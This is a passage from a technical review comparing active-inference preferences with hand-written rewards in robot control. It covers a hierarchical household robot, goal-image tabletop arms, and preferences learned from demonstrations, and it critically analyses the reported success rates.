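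Active inference is one way to shrink the behaviour tree. Another existing method builds the whole tree automatically from the final goal, so the designer writes only one node. According to the Delft team, the disadvantage of that method is that the designer can't add safety checks to particular parts of the tree. The team also notes that "the core principle is independent from the techniques chosen", and suggests that other methods could replace either the behaviour tree or active inference.

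### Goals within goals

Pezzato later worked with Ozan Çatal and others at the research lab of VERSES, an AI company, on a more ambitious system. Their July 2025 paper, *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, describes a simulated robot that does chores in apartments.

The chores come from a benchmark for home robots introduced in *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021). The robot is a Fetch, which has wheels, a seven-jointed arm, and cameras on its head and arm. In the TidyHouse task, it moves five objects between open surfaces such as tables and counters. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts another in. In SetTable, it takes a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge, puts both on a table, and closes the drawer and fridge.

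For each object, the robot receives a starting position and a destination. It succeeds if it leaves the object within 15 cm of the destination, so a bowl left there upside down still counts.

The VERSES team turned these positions into movements using a hierarchy in which "actions at one level become the preferences of the level below". The top level tracks whether the robot is at the pickup point, at the destination or elsewhere, and whether the object is at the pickup point, in the gripper or at the destination. It uses this to choose a skill, such as moving or picking up.

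If the robot has to pick something up, the next level chooses an approach direction, which becomes the goal for the level below. If the attempt fails, the robot tries a different direction. If the robot has to cross the apartment, a standard route-finding algorithm, A\*, plots a path on a floor map, and each point along the path becomes a goal in turn.

The lowest level moves the wheels and joints using attractors, as the reaching arms did. Its targets can be joint angles, a hand position, a base position, or a combination of these. The arm's prediction error also influences the wheels, so the robot drives closer when an object is out of reach.

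An attractor by itself could pull the hand straight into a cupboard. The designers therefore added a term that pushes the arm away from nearby obstacles:

push = k × (1/d − 1/γ) / d²

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, γ is the distance at which the push begins, and k sets its strength. If γ is 30 cm, the push is 16 times as strong at 10 cm as at 20 cm. A similar term keeps the joints within their limits. The controller adds these pushes to the pull toward the target, so the designers have to balance them, much as a reward designer has to balance progress against collisions.

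### Opening a fridge, one target at a time

A preference for holding the apple doesn't tell the robot how to open a fridge. The designers supplied this knowledge by writing each skill as a fixed list of targets. The skill called "Pick" has five steps:

1. Unfold the arm to a set of joint angles.
2. Move the hand above the object.
3. Move the hand to the object and grasp it.
4. Withdraw the hand.
5. Fold the arm.

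"PickFromFridge" is longer. The robot unfolds its arm, moves its hand to the handle and grasps it. The hand pulls the door partly open along a circular path, and the arm retreats. The hand then moves in a straight line from behind the door to push it fully open. The robot picks up the object, drives to the left of the door, and pushes it shut along a straight line. The designers had to work out all these movements in advance, and a door hinged on the other side would probably need a different list.

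The main system they compared theirs with learned its skills through rewards. Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, wrote a reward with nine terms for picking up an object. It gave points for moving the hand closer to the object, grasping it, returning the hand to a resting position and completing the task. It deducted points for collisions, picking up the wrong object, dropping the object and taking time.

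Both teams divided picking up an object into approaching, grasping and withdrawing. As with the mountain car, the list of targets gave the robot most of the movements that it had to discover through practice when given a reward.

Both teams also divided each chore into separate skills. Szot and colleagues had tried to write one reward for teaching a robot an entire chore, but this "remained out of our reach despite prolonged effort". When Gu and colleagues tried the same approach with better rewards, the robot succeeded only 1.8% of the time. It learned to carry objects to their destinations but not to let go of them, so the team made the gripper open automatically during the tests. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a later version of the benchmark, still divides the chores into skills. These results support giving robots a sequence of smaller goals, whether the designer writes them as preferences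 or rewards.

### Training time and hand-tuning

The active inference system did better on all three chores:

| Task | Active inference | Reward-trained skills |
|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 72.5% | 71% |
| PrepareGroceries | 77% | 64% |
| SetTable | 50% | 29% |
| Overall | 66.5% | 54.7% |

A chore counts as complete only if every stage succeeds, so small errors add up. SetTable has eight stages, so a 50% success rate for the whole chore corresponds to about 92% per stage on average.

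The reward-trained system needed 6,400 training episodes for each chore and 100 million steps for each of its seven skills. At the simulator's usual rate of 30 steps per simulated second, 700 million steps amount to about nine months of practice. The real total was higher, because Gu and colleagues trained separate versions of the skills for each chore.

The VERSES team instead tuned each skill by hand over a handful of episodes, then tested the robot in unfamiliar apartments. This saved much computing time, but experts had to write the lists of targets and adjust the controller. The team doesn't report how many hours this took, so it's unclear which approach used fewer resources overall. The researchers also write that they chose the settings for avoiding obstacles and joint limits "to achieve sufficient performance in the test cases". If those cases included the apartments used for the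 final results, the success rates may overstate how well the settings would work elsewhere.

VERSES promoted the result as a step toward deploying robots without training. The Robot Report, a trade publication, repeated the company's claim that the system adapts by exploring its surroundings. The robot used its cameras to build a three-dimensional map of obstacles as it moved, but it received the floor map in advance.

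### What the designers wrote by hand

The two systems required different kinds of work:

| Part of the task | Active inference | Reward-trained skills |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the skills | A model of where the robot and the object are | A perfect task planner |
| Performing a skill | A fixed list of joint, hand and base targets | A reward function with several weighted terms |
| Avoiding obstacles | Pushes, each with a strength and a starting distance | Penalties for collisions |
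| Crossing the apartment | A floor map, A\* and rules for when the robot has arrived | A reward for reaching a suitable area |
| Recovering from a failed grasp | A set of approach directions | No second attempt at a skill |
| Controlling the body | Arm and wheel geometry, precisions and gains | Mostly learned during training |

The gains include one for the pull of each target and two that set how strongly the wheels respond to errors in the positions of the base and the arm. The robot counts as having arrived when it is within 0.8 metres and 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of its target. These limits can be loose because the next skill can move the base again if necessary.

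### Preferences or prior knowledge?

The higher success rates don't show that preferences are better than rewards, because the systems differed in many other ways. The active inference system had the floor plan, the open or closed state of each door and drawer, and an exact description of the robot's arm and wheels. Szot and colleagues' original benchmark rules prohibited prebuilt maps and knowledge of how containers open.

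The reward-trained system also had help from a perfect planner, which chose its next skill, and a perfect position sensor, which tracked its location. In both systems, an object within 15 cm of the hand could snap into the gripper, so neither result is much evidence of how well a robot would grasp real objects.

Earlier experiments by Szot and colleagues suggest that this kind of help can make a large difference. They tested a conventional motion planner, which requires no training, on picking up objects in unfamiliar layouts. It succeeded 72.7% of the time using the robot's own sensors, and 80.0% of the time with perfect knowledge of the scene and perfect control of the arm. On TidyHouse, the planner did better than reward-trained skills when both had perfect navigation, but worse when both had to use learned navigation. So a robot that doesn't use active inference can sometimes beat a trained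 one if it has enough information.

The differences between the chores also fit this explanation. On TidyHouse, where nothing has to be opened, the two systems were only 1.5 percentage points apart, which could easily be due to chance. The gap was largest on SetTable, where the active inference robot had information about whether the drawer and fridge were open and detailed instructions for opening them. But it also led by 13 points on PrepareGroceries, where the fridge is already open, so information about doors can't explain the whole difference. Its ability to retry a failed grasp from another direction may also have helped. A reward-trained robot could do the same if a program detected its failures and made it try again.

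The reward-trained system's results also depended heavily on how the reward was written. Under an earlier version of the navigation reward, the robot had one designated place to stand and earned points for turning toward the object only once it was within 0.9 metres of that place. A robot that arrived backward could therefore earn more points by turning around. Gu and colleagues warned that this could teach it to approach its target backward.

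The new reward accepted any position in a suitable area, penalised collisions and no longer rewarded turning. With the same type of picking and placing skills, it raised the average success rate in unfamiliar apartments from 36.2% to 55.0%. This gain of almost 19 points is larger than the 12-point gap between the active inference system and the best reward-trained one, so an even better reward might have closed that gap.

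The attractors avoid this loophole because the robot gets no reward for turning around. Their designers can still make other mistakes, such as choosing a withdrawal path that knocks the object against a shelf. To find out whether preferences themselves help, researchers would have to give both systems the same map, planner and chance to retry, and change only how the goal is written.

### Replacing the hand-written parts

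Lanillos and colleagues note that a robot's model of the world can come from an expert or from learning. Experts wrote most of the model for both the shop and household robots, but later systems may need less of this work. *Zero-shot Structure Learning and Planning for Autonomous Robot Navigation using Active Inference* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that builds its own map of places and the connections between them as it explores. Verbelen also worked on the household robot, whose designers want it to build its own map and use its cameras to tell whether doors and drawers are open. They also suggest that it could learn its skills from demonstrations instead of relying on hand-written lists of targets.

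## A tabletop robot whose goal is a photograph

The household robot's designers had to list hand and joint targets for every skill. A photograph can replace much of that list. Someone arranges the scene as it should look at the end and photographs it, without working out joint angles or coordinates for the goal, and the robot acts to make its camera image match the photograph.

Researchers at Ghent University tested this idea in simulation four years before it worked well on a tabletop arm. In *Contrastive Active Inference*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021) criticized several earlier experiments for replacing the agent's preferred outcomes with ordinary rewards, which gave up the framework's main attraction. They gave their agents pictures as goals instead, and found that the obvious way of comparing them worked badly.

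### Why matching pixels works badly

The obvious way to turn a goal image into a preference is to centre a narrow peak on each colour value in the image. The Ghent team's images were 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the preference consisted of 12,288 peaks. The agent predicted the image its actions would produce and scored that image by its probability under this preference.

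In the Reacher task, a simulated arm with two links has to put its tip inside a sphere. The background never changes and the arm is thin, so every image looks much like the goal image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the goal scored 1.00 and a completely different arm position scored 0.98. An agent that learns by trying to raise its score gets almost no guidance from such a small difference.

Comparing pixels can also mislead the agent about how much work remains. If the goal is behind a closed door, the view of the door looks nothing like the goal image, even though the agent only has to open the door. The comparison also requires the agent's model to generate an image of the whole scene for every future it considers, including details that have nothing to do with the task.

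The contrastive version never redraws the image. A neural network computes a number, f(o, s), that measures how well an image o fits an internal state s. During training, the network sees each state with the image that really belongs to it and with many images from other moments, and it learns to give the true pair a high number and the false pairs low ones. The agent then scores a future state like this:

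score(s) = f(goal image, s) − ln [average of exp f(o′, s) over other images o′]

A state scores well if it fits the goal image better than it fits other images. If a static background adds 4 to every value of f, it adds 4 to both terms and cancels out, so only the differences between images affect the score.

### Pictures against rewards

The team compared this agent with one that matched pixels and with two versions of Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that also learns a model of its world. Both versions of Dreamer received the task's reward, while the active inference agents received only the goal image. The team still used the reward to measure the success of all four agents.

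In Reacher, the contrastive agent was the fastest to reach consistently high rewards, and the pixel-matching agent failed in every run. In a small grid world, the goal image showed the agent standing on a green tile. The contrastive agent did about as well as the Dreamers on a 6×6 grid and somewhat worse on an 8×8 grid. Its scores on the larger grid were high in all four corners, presumably because the green tile was also in a corner and the views looked alike.

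One version of Reacher had videos playing in the background and small changes in colour and camera angle. The goal image still showed the original plain blue background, so no view in the new setting could match it exactly. Surprisingly, the contrastive agent still succeeded, while the standard Dreamer failed because its model used its capacity to redraw the videos. A Dreamer with a contrastive model also succeeded, so the resistance to distraction comes from the contrastive training, and an agent can have this resistance whether its goal is given as a reward or as an image.

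These results show that a picture can replace a reward, but they give little evidence about which is easier to supply. The rewards in both tasks were already simple to state, since the agent earns points for touching the sphere or reaching the tile. The reward for Reacher also works wherever the sphere is, whereas the team had to fix the sphere in one place for the picture to make sense.

Mazzaglia and colleagues also warned that an agent that has never seen the goal may settle for the most similar state it has seen. Their agent's score did not include information gain, as Nuijten and de Vries point out, so the agent had no particular incentive to search for the goal.

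Other teams soon used goal images on physical robots. In *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) used them for a humanoid that handled objects. They also let the goal be a process, such as moving around an object. Shingo Murata's group at Keio University combined the contrastive method with human demonstrations. According to the Japanese funding agency JST, their robot succeeded in 96% of its attempts to reach for an object, compared with 71% for an earlier method.

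### Balls, a pot and a lid

The Keio group gave its next robot a harder task. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) used a small arm with five joints and a gripper. In front of it were a dish, a pot with a lid, and a pan, along with a blue ball, a red ball, or both. A camera faced the scene from the far side of the table. A goal was a photograph of, for example, the blue ball in the pan.

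The team went back to comparing pixels. The preference is a bell curve centred on the photograph:

ln P\*(o) = −γ Σ (o − o_pref)² + constant

Here o is a predicted image, o_pref is the photograph, and the sum runs over all 15,360 colour values in an image of 64 by 80 pixels. The preference precision, γ, equals 1/(2σ²), where σ is the width of the bell curve. It sets how strong the preference is, as λ does in the conversion from rewards.

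The robot learned from demonstrations how to move and what its movements do. People steered the arm through eight kinds of movement, such as taking a ball from the dish to the pan, and recorded each workable pair of movements five times. Only the photograph specified which result the robot should prefer.

Three neural networks learned from the recordings. The first is a world model, a generative model learned from data instead of built by a designer. It predicts camera images and has two parts that change at different speeds. Fujii and Murata expected the slow part to keep track of where the balls and the lid are, and the fast part to hold more immediate information.

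The second network compresses ten seconds of arm movement into a short code. Each code combines one entry from each of two lists of eight, so there are 64 possible codes, which the team calls abstract actions. The first entry gives a rough version of the movement and the second corrects it. Ideally, each abstract action stands for a recognisable movement, such as lifting the lid.

The third network links the other two. Given the current state and an abstract action, it predicts in a single step what the slow part of the state will be ten seconds later.

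To choose what to do, the robot goes through four steps:

1. It predicts the slow state that each of the 64 abstract actions would lead to.
2. It turns each predicted state into predicted images.
3. It computes the expected free energy of each action from the information gain and the squared difference between the predicted images and the photograph.
4. It converts the action with the lowest score back into joint angles and carries it out.

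Evaluating all 64 actions takes 2.37 milliseconds. Predicting every intermediate moment instead would take 71.8.

Pixel matching failed completely in the Ghent team's Reacher task. One likely reason it worked here is that this robot only has to use the score to rank 64 finished movements, not to learn how to move. A difference between 0.98 and 1.00 is enough to rank two movements correctly.

### How often the arm succeeded

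The team ran 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid. A trial succeeded if the right object was in the right place within ten seconds, which left time for only one abstract action.

For comparison, the team trained a goal-conditioned diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. This policy received the same kind of goal photograph and the two latest camera images. The team also tested their own system without the two-speed world model, and without the network that jumps ahead.

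| System | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening the lid | Closing the lid | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 24.4% |
| One-speed world model | 41.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| No jumping ahead | 40.0% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.2% |

The totals for the full system and the diffusion policy correspond to 116 and 40 successes in 164 trials. The total for the one-speed model doesn't quite match the results in its row, which give about 49%. The full system came second only in opening the lid, where it trailed by one trial if the team divided the lid trials equally.

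The system without the jump used the same photographs, preference and 64 movements as the full system, but its predictions were worse and it succeeded only about half as often. So most of the success depends on how well the robot predicts the result of a movement, which the choice of goal doesn't affect.

For the same reason, the large lead over the diffusion policy isn't evidence that preferences are better than rewards. No robot in the experiment learned from a reward. Both main competitors received a photograph. The leading method predicted results and compared them with the photograph, while the diffusion policy went directly from photograph to movement and often failed to grasp the ball or put it down properly. Both could also take a new photograph without retraining, which makes them more convenient than a robot trained on one fixed reward. That advantage comes from using goal images,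 with or without active inference.

### When the robot predicts a success that won't happen

Most of the full system's failures came from wrong predictions. In some trials, the robot chose a movement that closed the gripper without grasping the ball, carried the empty gripper across the table and opened it over the pan. The movement had received an excellent score because the world model predicted an image with the ball in the pan, which matched the photograph.

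Fujii and Murata show a similar error in a scene that contained only a blue ball. For one abstract action, the model predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan. The action normally moved a ball from the pot to the pan, and nobody had demonstrated it with an empty pot. The model had apparently learned that a ball appears in the pan after this movement, whether or not the pot held one.

In these trials, the goal photograph correctly showed what the team wanted. But the robot compares the photograph only with its predictions of the future, which can be wrong. Choosing the best of 64 predictions makes this problem worse, because a prediction that wrongly shows the robot reaching the goal will usually beat an accurate one that shows it falling slightly short.

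A reward has the same weakness if a robot uses it to score predicted results. A robot that learns by trial and error in the real world is better protected, because it gets no reward if its gripper is empty, even if the movement looked promising. The Keio robot could have noticed its mistake from the next camera image, but the trials ended before it could try again.

### Moving the ball or looking in the pot

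The information gain in the robot's score should make it look for things it can't see. To test this, the team put the blue ball in the pan and closed the lid on the pot, so that the robot couldn't tell whether the pot contained a red ball. They then compared two of the 64 abstract actions at two settings of γ:

| Preference precision | Move the blue ball to the dish | Open the lid |
|---|---|---|
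| γ = 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 |
| γ = 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 |

Lower is better, so the robot moved the ball at the high setting and opened the lid at the low one. Earlier work from the group, *Policy Selection by a Real-World Robot Based on Preference Precision* (Igari, Fujii and Murata, 2024), similarly switched a real robot between exploring and pursuing its goal by adjusting the same number.

Each of the four scores is γ times the squared difference from the photograph, minus the information gain. If the predictions were the same at both settings of γ, we can work out both terms from the scores. The squared difference was about 421 for moving the ball and 1,450 for opening the lid, and the information gains were about 4.7 and 6.3 nats.

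At γ = 100, the photograph therefore contributes tens of thousands to each score and the information contributes about five, so the robot practically ignores what it might learn. At γ = 0.0001, the photograph contributes less than 0.2, and the robot practically ignores its goal. The robot's choice would change at a γ of about 0.0015, and only values fairly near that point would make it weigh the information against the goal.

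A designer would have trouble guessing this value in advance, and it also depends on the camera. Doubling the image's height and width would roughly quadruple the squared difference, because four times as many pixels would differ, but the pot would hold no more information. The value of γ at which the robot switches actions would then fall to about a quarter of what it was, even though the photograph and table are the same.

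Opening the lid also didn't help with the task. The robot learned whether there was a red ball in the pot, but it didn't need to know that to move the blue one. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they didn't test whether exploring helps the robot solve tasks, and that switching to exploration "still relies on a manually tuned hyperparameter."

A wheeled robot from the same lab provides better evidence that looking around can help. In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, a TurtleBot 4 had to drive to the place where a goal photograph was taken, in a room where similar black chairs lined three walls. When it started facing those chairs, it couldn't tell where it was, and it succeeded in 78% of trials with information gain in its score and 28% without. When it started with a distinctive view, information gain made little difference (72% and 78%). Each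 figure comes from 18 trials.

The designers still had to decide when the robot should stop looking and start driving to its goal. They did so with a schedule for the precision:

precision = 0.08 + 2.92 / (1 + exp[−0.6(n − 10)])

Here n counts the robot's decisions. The precision starts at about 0.09, passes 1.5 at the tenth decision and levels off at 3. The robot's preference is therefore weak at first, even if it recognises its surroundings immediately, and strong after 15 decisions, even if it is still lost. The team describes the schedule as a heuristic and calls automatic adjustment an open issue.

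Simulated agents with much simpler goals need similar settings. In *JAXbounce* (2026), an agent plays a game like Pong and prefers a collision signal close to 1. Its designers chose the width of the bell curve around that value and multiplied the goal term by a chosen factor of 5.

### The drawer and the light bulb

Fujii and Murata also tried their system on *CALVIN* (2021), a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light bulb and an LED. The benchmark was designed for robots that follow written instructions, but they again specified each goal with an image.

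| System | Sliding door | Drawer | Light bulb | LED | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.8% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 37.5% |
| Diffusion policy | 1.6% | 68.3% | 52.6% | 16.7% | 34.8% |

The full system was far better with the door and the drawer, but it never switched the light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did more than half the time. Fujii and Murata don't explain this failure.

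The following explanation is an inference from how the preference works. A door or a drawer covers a large part of the image, and a lamp covers very little. Suppose that switching on the lamp changes 20 pixel values by 1 each, and that the arm covers 200 values that change by 0.5 when it is out of place. The robot compares two movements:

| Predicted result | Error from the lamp | Error from the arm | Total |
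|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, arm out of place | 0 | 200 × 0.5² = 50 | 50 |
| Lamp off, arm in place | 20 × 1² = 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot would leave the lamp off and move its arm to the position shown in the photograph. Raising the precision wouldn't help, since it multiplies both totals by the same amount.

The world model might also fail to predict the lamp at all. In the talk *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, Murata (2026) explained that models trained to redraw images tend to pick up large structures, such as the background, while contrastive models tend to pick up small objects. The tabletop robot and the one at the simulated desk both used models trained to redraw images.

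The diffusion policy's success shows that the goal images contained enough information about the bulb. The policy doesn't add up pixel errors, so a large arm doesn't automatically outweigh a small lamp. But both systems' low scores on the LED suggest that something else may be involved. Perhaps none of the 64 abstract actions worked the bulb's switch properly. Researchers could test the pixel-error explanation by scoring only the part of the image around the lamp. If the robot still failed, the problem would be its movements or predictions.

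### Everything else in the picture

The lamp example shows a general difficulty with photographs as goals. A person who photographs a ball in a pan wants the ball in the pan, but the preference set by the photograph also gives high probability to the arm's position at that moment, the shadows on the table and the colours in the background, with the same precision for each pixel. A written instruction such as "turn on the light bulb" leaves these details out. Robots that follow instructions now do well on the same simulated desk. The model in *XR-1* (2025) completes an average of 4.3 out of five tasks in a row, although it differs from the Keio system in many other ways.

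For the wheeled robot, the Keio group trained a separate network to convert each image into a short list of features, which they compared instead of pixels. The distance between two lists reflected the distance between the places where the robot recorded the images. This measure suits driving, where location matters, but it would not suit a goal such as switching on a lamp, which can be on or off while the robot stands in the same spot. When the team changed the colours of some stools or added new ones, the success rate fell from 75% to 37.5% over 16 trials. The unfamiliar stools may have impaired both the world model's predictions and the comparison with the goal.

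Murata also describes a method that mixes redrawing with contrastive training in proportions set by a weight, α. In two simulated tasks, Reacher and catching a ball in a cup, the best value of α was 1,000. The method lets the designer make small objects count for more, but the designer must also choose α.

A more direct fix would be to give each pixel its own precision, set to zero wherever the picture doesn't matter. In the lamp example, ignoring the arm would reduce the error to 0 with the lamp on and leave it at 20 with the lamp off, so the robot would choose correctly. But someone would have to mark the relevant pixels for every new photograph, and a mask drawn around the lamp would be wrong as soon as the camera moved.

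## Robots that learn their preferences from demonstrations or experience

A single photograph can't show which of its details matter, but several examples of success could, because the important details should be the same in all of them. The Keio group used demonstrations to teach its robot the effects of its movements, but still specified the goal with a photograph. Other researchers have used demonstrations, or the agent's own experience, to learn the preference distribution itself.

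### Preferring what an expert would see next

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, describe the choice of a preference as "the same question as how to design the rewards." They point out that most designers give the agent one fixed target for every moment, which doesn't suit a task with a detour, like the mountain car. Their alternative is a preference for what the agent should observe next, given what it observes now. The agent learns this from an expert in four steps:

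1. Record what the expert observes, and pair each observation with the one that follows it.
2. Train a neural network to predict the second observation in each pair from the first. Its predictions are the preference distribution, P\*.
3. While the agent practises, give it a reward, R, after every action.
4. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise that reward.

The reward in the third step is:

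R = ln P\*(next observation | current observation) + ln [q(s′ | o′) / p(s′ | s, a)]

The first term is high when the agent sees what the expert would probably have seen. The second, the information term, compares the agent's estimate of its new state s′ after the new observation o′ with what its model predicted from the old state s and the action a.

Reinforcement learning can handle the fourth step because the lowest achievable expected free energy, G, follows this rule:

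G(s) = min over actions of E[−R + G(s′)]

This is the equation that reinforcement learning uses to define the value of a state, with the signs reversed.

The method of Shin and colleagues is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain good behaviour. In their method, this reward is the logarithm of the learned preference. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) recommend inverse reinforcement learning for robotics and driving, where they consider it impossible to write a suitable reward by hand.

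The first term, summed over an episode, is the log probability that the expert would have produced the same sequence of observations. The agent's goal is therefore to produce a run that looks like the expert's, whatever the expert was trying to do. Suppose an expert approaches a charger 20 times, docks 18 times and misses twice. The learned preference is 0.9 for docking and 0.1 for missing, which gives rewards of −0.11 and −2.30. A clumsier expert would produce a weaker preference for docking, even if the robot's owner cared just as much about docking. The strength of a learned preference depends on how consistent the expert was, whereas designers choose the strength of a preference they write by hand.

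The team used 5,000 pairs of observations and tested the method on three simulated tasks: the mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip up high. With a fixed target, the mountain car agent learned very little, and the pole-balancing agent learned more slowly than with the learned preference. The information term made little difference. Early in the pole task it even slowed learning, probably because the agent's model was still poor. (The paper numbers its test conditions differently in its table and its discussion, which makes these findings hard to check against its graphs.)

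The learned preference worked better than an older inverse reinforcement learning method on the mountain car and the pole. But behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions, did about as well on the mountain car and better on the pole. On tasks this simple, there is little reason to learn a preference if a recording of the expert's actions is available. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their training is unstable and that they tested it only in simple environments.

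Their experts were artificial agents from a public collection that had already learned the tasks through reinforcement learning. Each agent had learned from a reward function that somebody wrote for its task, and the preference network then learned from the agent. The experiment shows that a network can recover a preference from behaviour, but that preference still depended on the designer's judgement in writing the original reward and choosing which agent to copy.

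### What a driver prefers and what a driver expects

Human demonstrations avoid this dependence on an earlier reward, but they are harder to interpret. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023), Wei, McDonald and colleagues fitted such a model to drone recordings of a Chinese highway. They selected 1,254 stretches, lasting 14 seconds on average, in which one car followed another. A program then adjusted the model's preferences and its assumptions about traffic to make the drivers' recorded accelerations as probable as possible. The resulting preference was strongest for staying 18 metres behind the car ahead and matching its speed.

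The recordings alone can't establish that drivers prefer this. A driver who follows closely may like a small gap, or may expect the gap to grow in the next few seconds. Either driver would press the pedals in the same way, and infinitely many combinations of preference and expectation could fit the data equally well. To choose among them, the team added a term that favours accurate models of traffic, which in effect assumes that drivers understand traffic fairly well.

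Shin and colleagues claim that their method removes this kind of ambiguity from inverse reinforcement learning. It does give a single answer, but only because it treats whatever usually happens to the expert next as what the expert prefers. A delay that the expert only tolerated would therefore become part of the goal.

The preferences a model can learn also depend on its inputs. Wei and colleagues left out the car's own speed because models that received it in earlier studies had learned to repeat the driver's previous action. The preferred gap therefore can't depend on speed, although a car covers 18 metres in 1.3 seconds at 50 km/h and in 0.65 seconds at 100 km/h. A preferred gap that doesn't change with speed may be acceptable in a model that imitates drivers on one stretch of road, but it would be a dangerous goal for a car that drives itself elsewhere. Anyone can see the problem by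 plotting the learned distribution and checking where it peaks, which isn't possible with a network that only copies actions because it has no such distribution.

Human demonstrations also take time to collect. Bajgar and colleagues reduce the number needed by calculating which situations would reveal most about the unknown reward and asking for demonstrations in those. So far they have tried this only in grid worlds.

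### Learning from successes and failures

In *R-AIF* (short for "robust active inference"), Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) present an agent that learns its preferences from both expert demonstrations and its own attempts, which can also show what success looks like. The agent controls simulated robots using camera images. The position of the goal changes between attempts, so a single photograph of the goal wouldn't work.

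R-AIF learns a world model similar to Dreamer's and a second network, called the preference model. From the current image, the preference model predicts which internal state should come next on the way to success. The world model can turn that state back into an image, so in effect the agent generates a new goal image at every step. In the grid world, designers had to write such intermediate goals themselves.

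Training relies on a procedure called self-revision. At the end of each episode, the program gives every time step a number, ρ. If the episode succeeded, ρ is positive, highest when the robot has reached its goal and smaller further back in time. If the episode failed, ρ is negative, and most negative at the end. For example, if ρ shrank by 10% for each step back in time (a made-up figure), it would be 0.35 ten steps before success and −0.35 ten steps before the end of a failed episode.

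The preference model then learns by minimising this quantity at each step:

loss = D(q(ŝ | o) ‖ p(ŝ | previous ŝ)) − ρ × sim(ŝ, s)

Here ŝ is the preference model's state, s is the world model's state at the same moment, and sim measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The divergence D applies only when ρ is positive, so the network learns to predict sequences of states only from successful episodes. The second term moves the preferred states toward states that led to success and away from states that led to failure. This method compares successes with failures, whereas the Ghent team's contrastive method compared matching images with mismatched ones.

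Because the agent's own successes are added to the training data, the preference can improve beyond the original demonstrations. But the labels are crude. If a robot approaches a block correctly, grips it, lifts it and then drops it, every step of that episode gets a negative label, including the good ones, although the penalties for the early steps are small.

### What still marks an episode as successful

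Self-revision can't begin until the episodes have been sorted into successes and failures. R-AIF does this with a function that returns 1 when the robot has achieved its goal and 0 when it hasn't. In a simulation, this test is easy to write because the program stores the exact position of every object. On a real table, someone would have to judge each attempt or build a sensor to detect success.

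The agent also still receives a reward. For each imagined step, it adds up three terms:

score = reward + similarity to the preferred state − information gain

The reward is 0 when the robot has achieved its goal and −1 otherwise, or 1 and 0 in some tasks. R-AIF keeps this reward but turns its rare yes-or-no signal into guidance at every step, so the designer doesn't have to write a reward for partial progress. The minus sign before the information gain, which is unusual, discourages actions whose results the agent's model is unsure about, although separate, very small bonuses encourage variety.

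Nguyen and colleagues compared R-AIF with DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement learning agent, on 16 tasks. These are the success rates on some of them, averaged over four training runs:

| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 100% | 90% |
| Pull a lever | 100% | 70% |
| Push an object | 60% | 10% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 10% | 0% |
| Open a door (Robosuite simulator) | 100% | 0% |
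| Lift a block (Robosuite simulator) | 40% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 79% | 59% |

R-AIF did better on nine tasks and equally well on the other seven. However, it started with recordings of successful episodes: about 22 for the mountain car, 6 for each task in the Meta-World simulator, and 40 for each Robosuite task. These came from agents trained by reinforcement learning on easier versions of the tasks that didn't require working out the state from images. The paper mentions such recordings only for R-AIF, and reports that DreamerV3 improved on the mountain car only after random exploration had produced enough successes. When a reward arrives only at the goal, even a few examples of reaching it are a large advantage. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the learned preference from that of the demonstrations.

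### Five demonstrations for everyone

A second study from the same laboratory, *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, April 2026), deals with this problem by giving every system the same five demonstrations per task. It also made the tasks harder for systems that merely copy, by adding noise to the robot's actions or moving the goal between episodes. A copying robot that makes a small error can end up in a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where it is likely to make a larger one.

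The new agent again learns to predict preferred states, using only steps from successful episodes. It can learn several preferred paths to the same goal and weights them according to the goal it has received, which can include a written instruction or an image. It then uses these paths differently from R-AIF. Instead of measuring how similar its imagined states are to the preferred ones, it compares the rewards it expects from each:

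score = r_o − (r_p − r_o) + α × entropy

r_o is the predicted reward for the state the agent imagines reaching, and r_p is the predicted reward for the preferred state at that moment. The difference in brackets is the preference regret. The entropy term gives a small bonus for uncertain outcomes, with α set to about 0.0003.

If the preferred path would earn 0.9 and the agent's own plan 0.6, the regret is 0.3 and the score is 0.3, ignoring the bonus. If the preferred path comes from a poor demonstration and would earn only 0.2, the regret is −0.4 and the same plan scores 1.0. The agent is therefore not penalized for departing from a bad example, as it would be if it scored plans by their similarity to the example.

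But the formula also makes the preference less important than its name suggests. It rearranges to 2r_o − r_p plus the bonus. For a given preferred path, r_p is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it can't change which of two plans scores higher. Before the bonus, a plan with an r_o of 0.6 beats one with an r_o of 0.3 by 0.6 points, whether r_p is 0.9 or 0.2. The demonstrations may have more influence through the network that chooses actions, which receives the preferred state as an input and is penalised by a separate training term for differing from the expert's actions.

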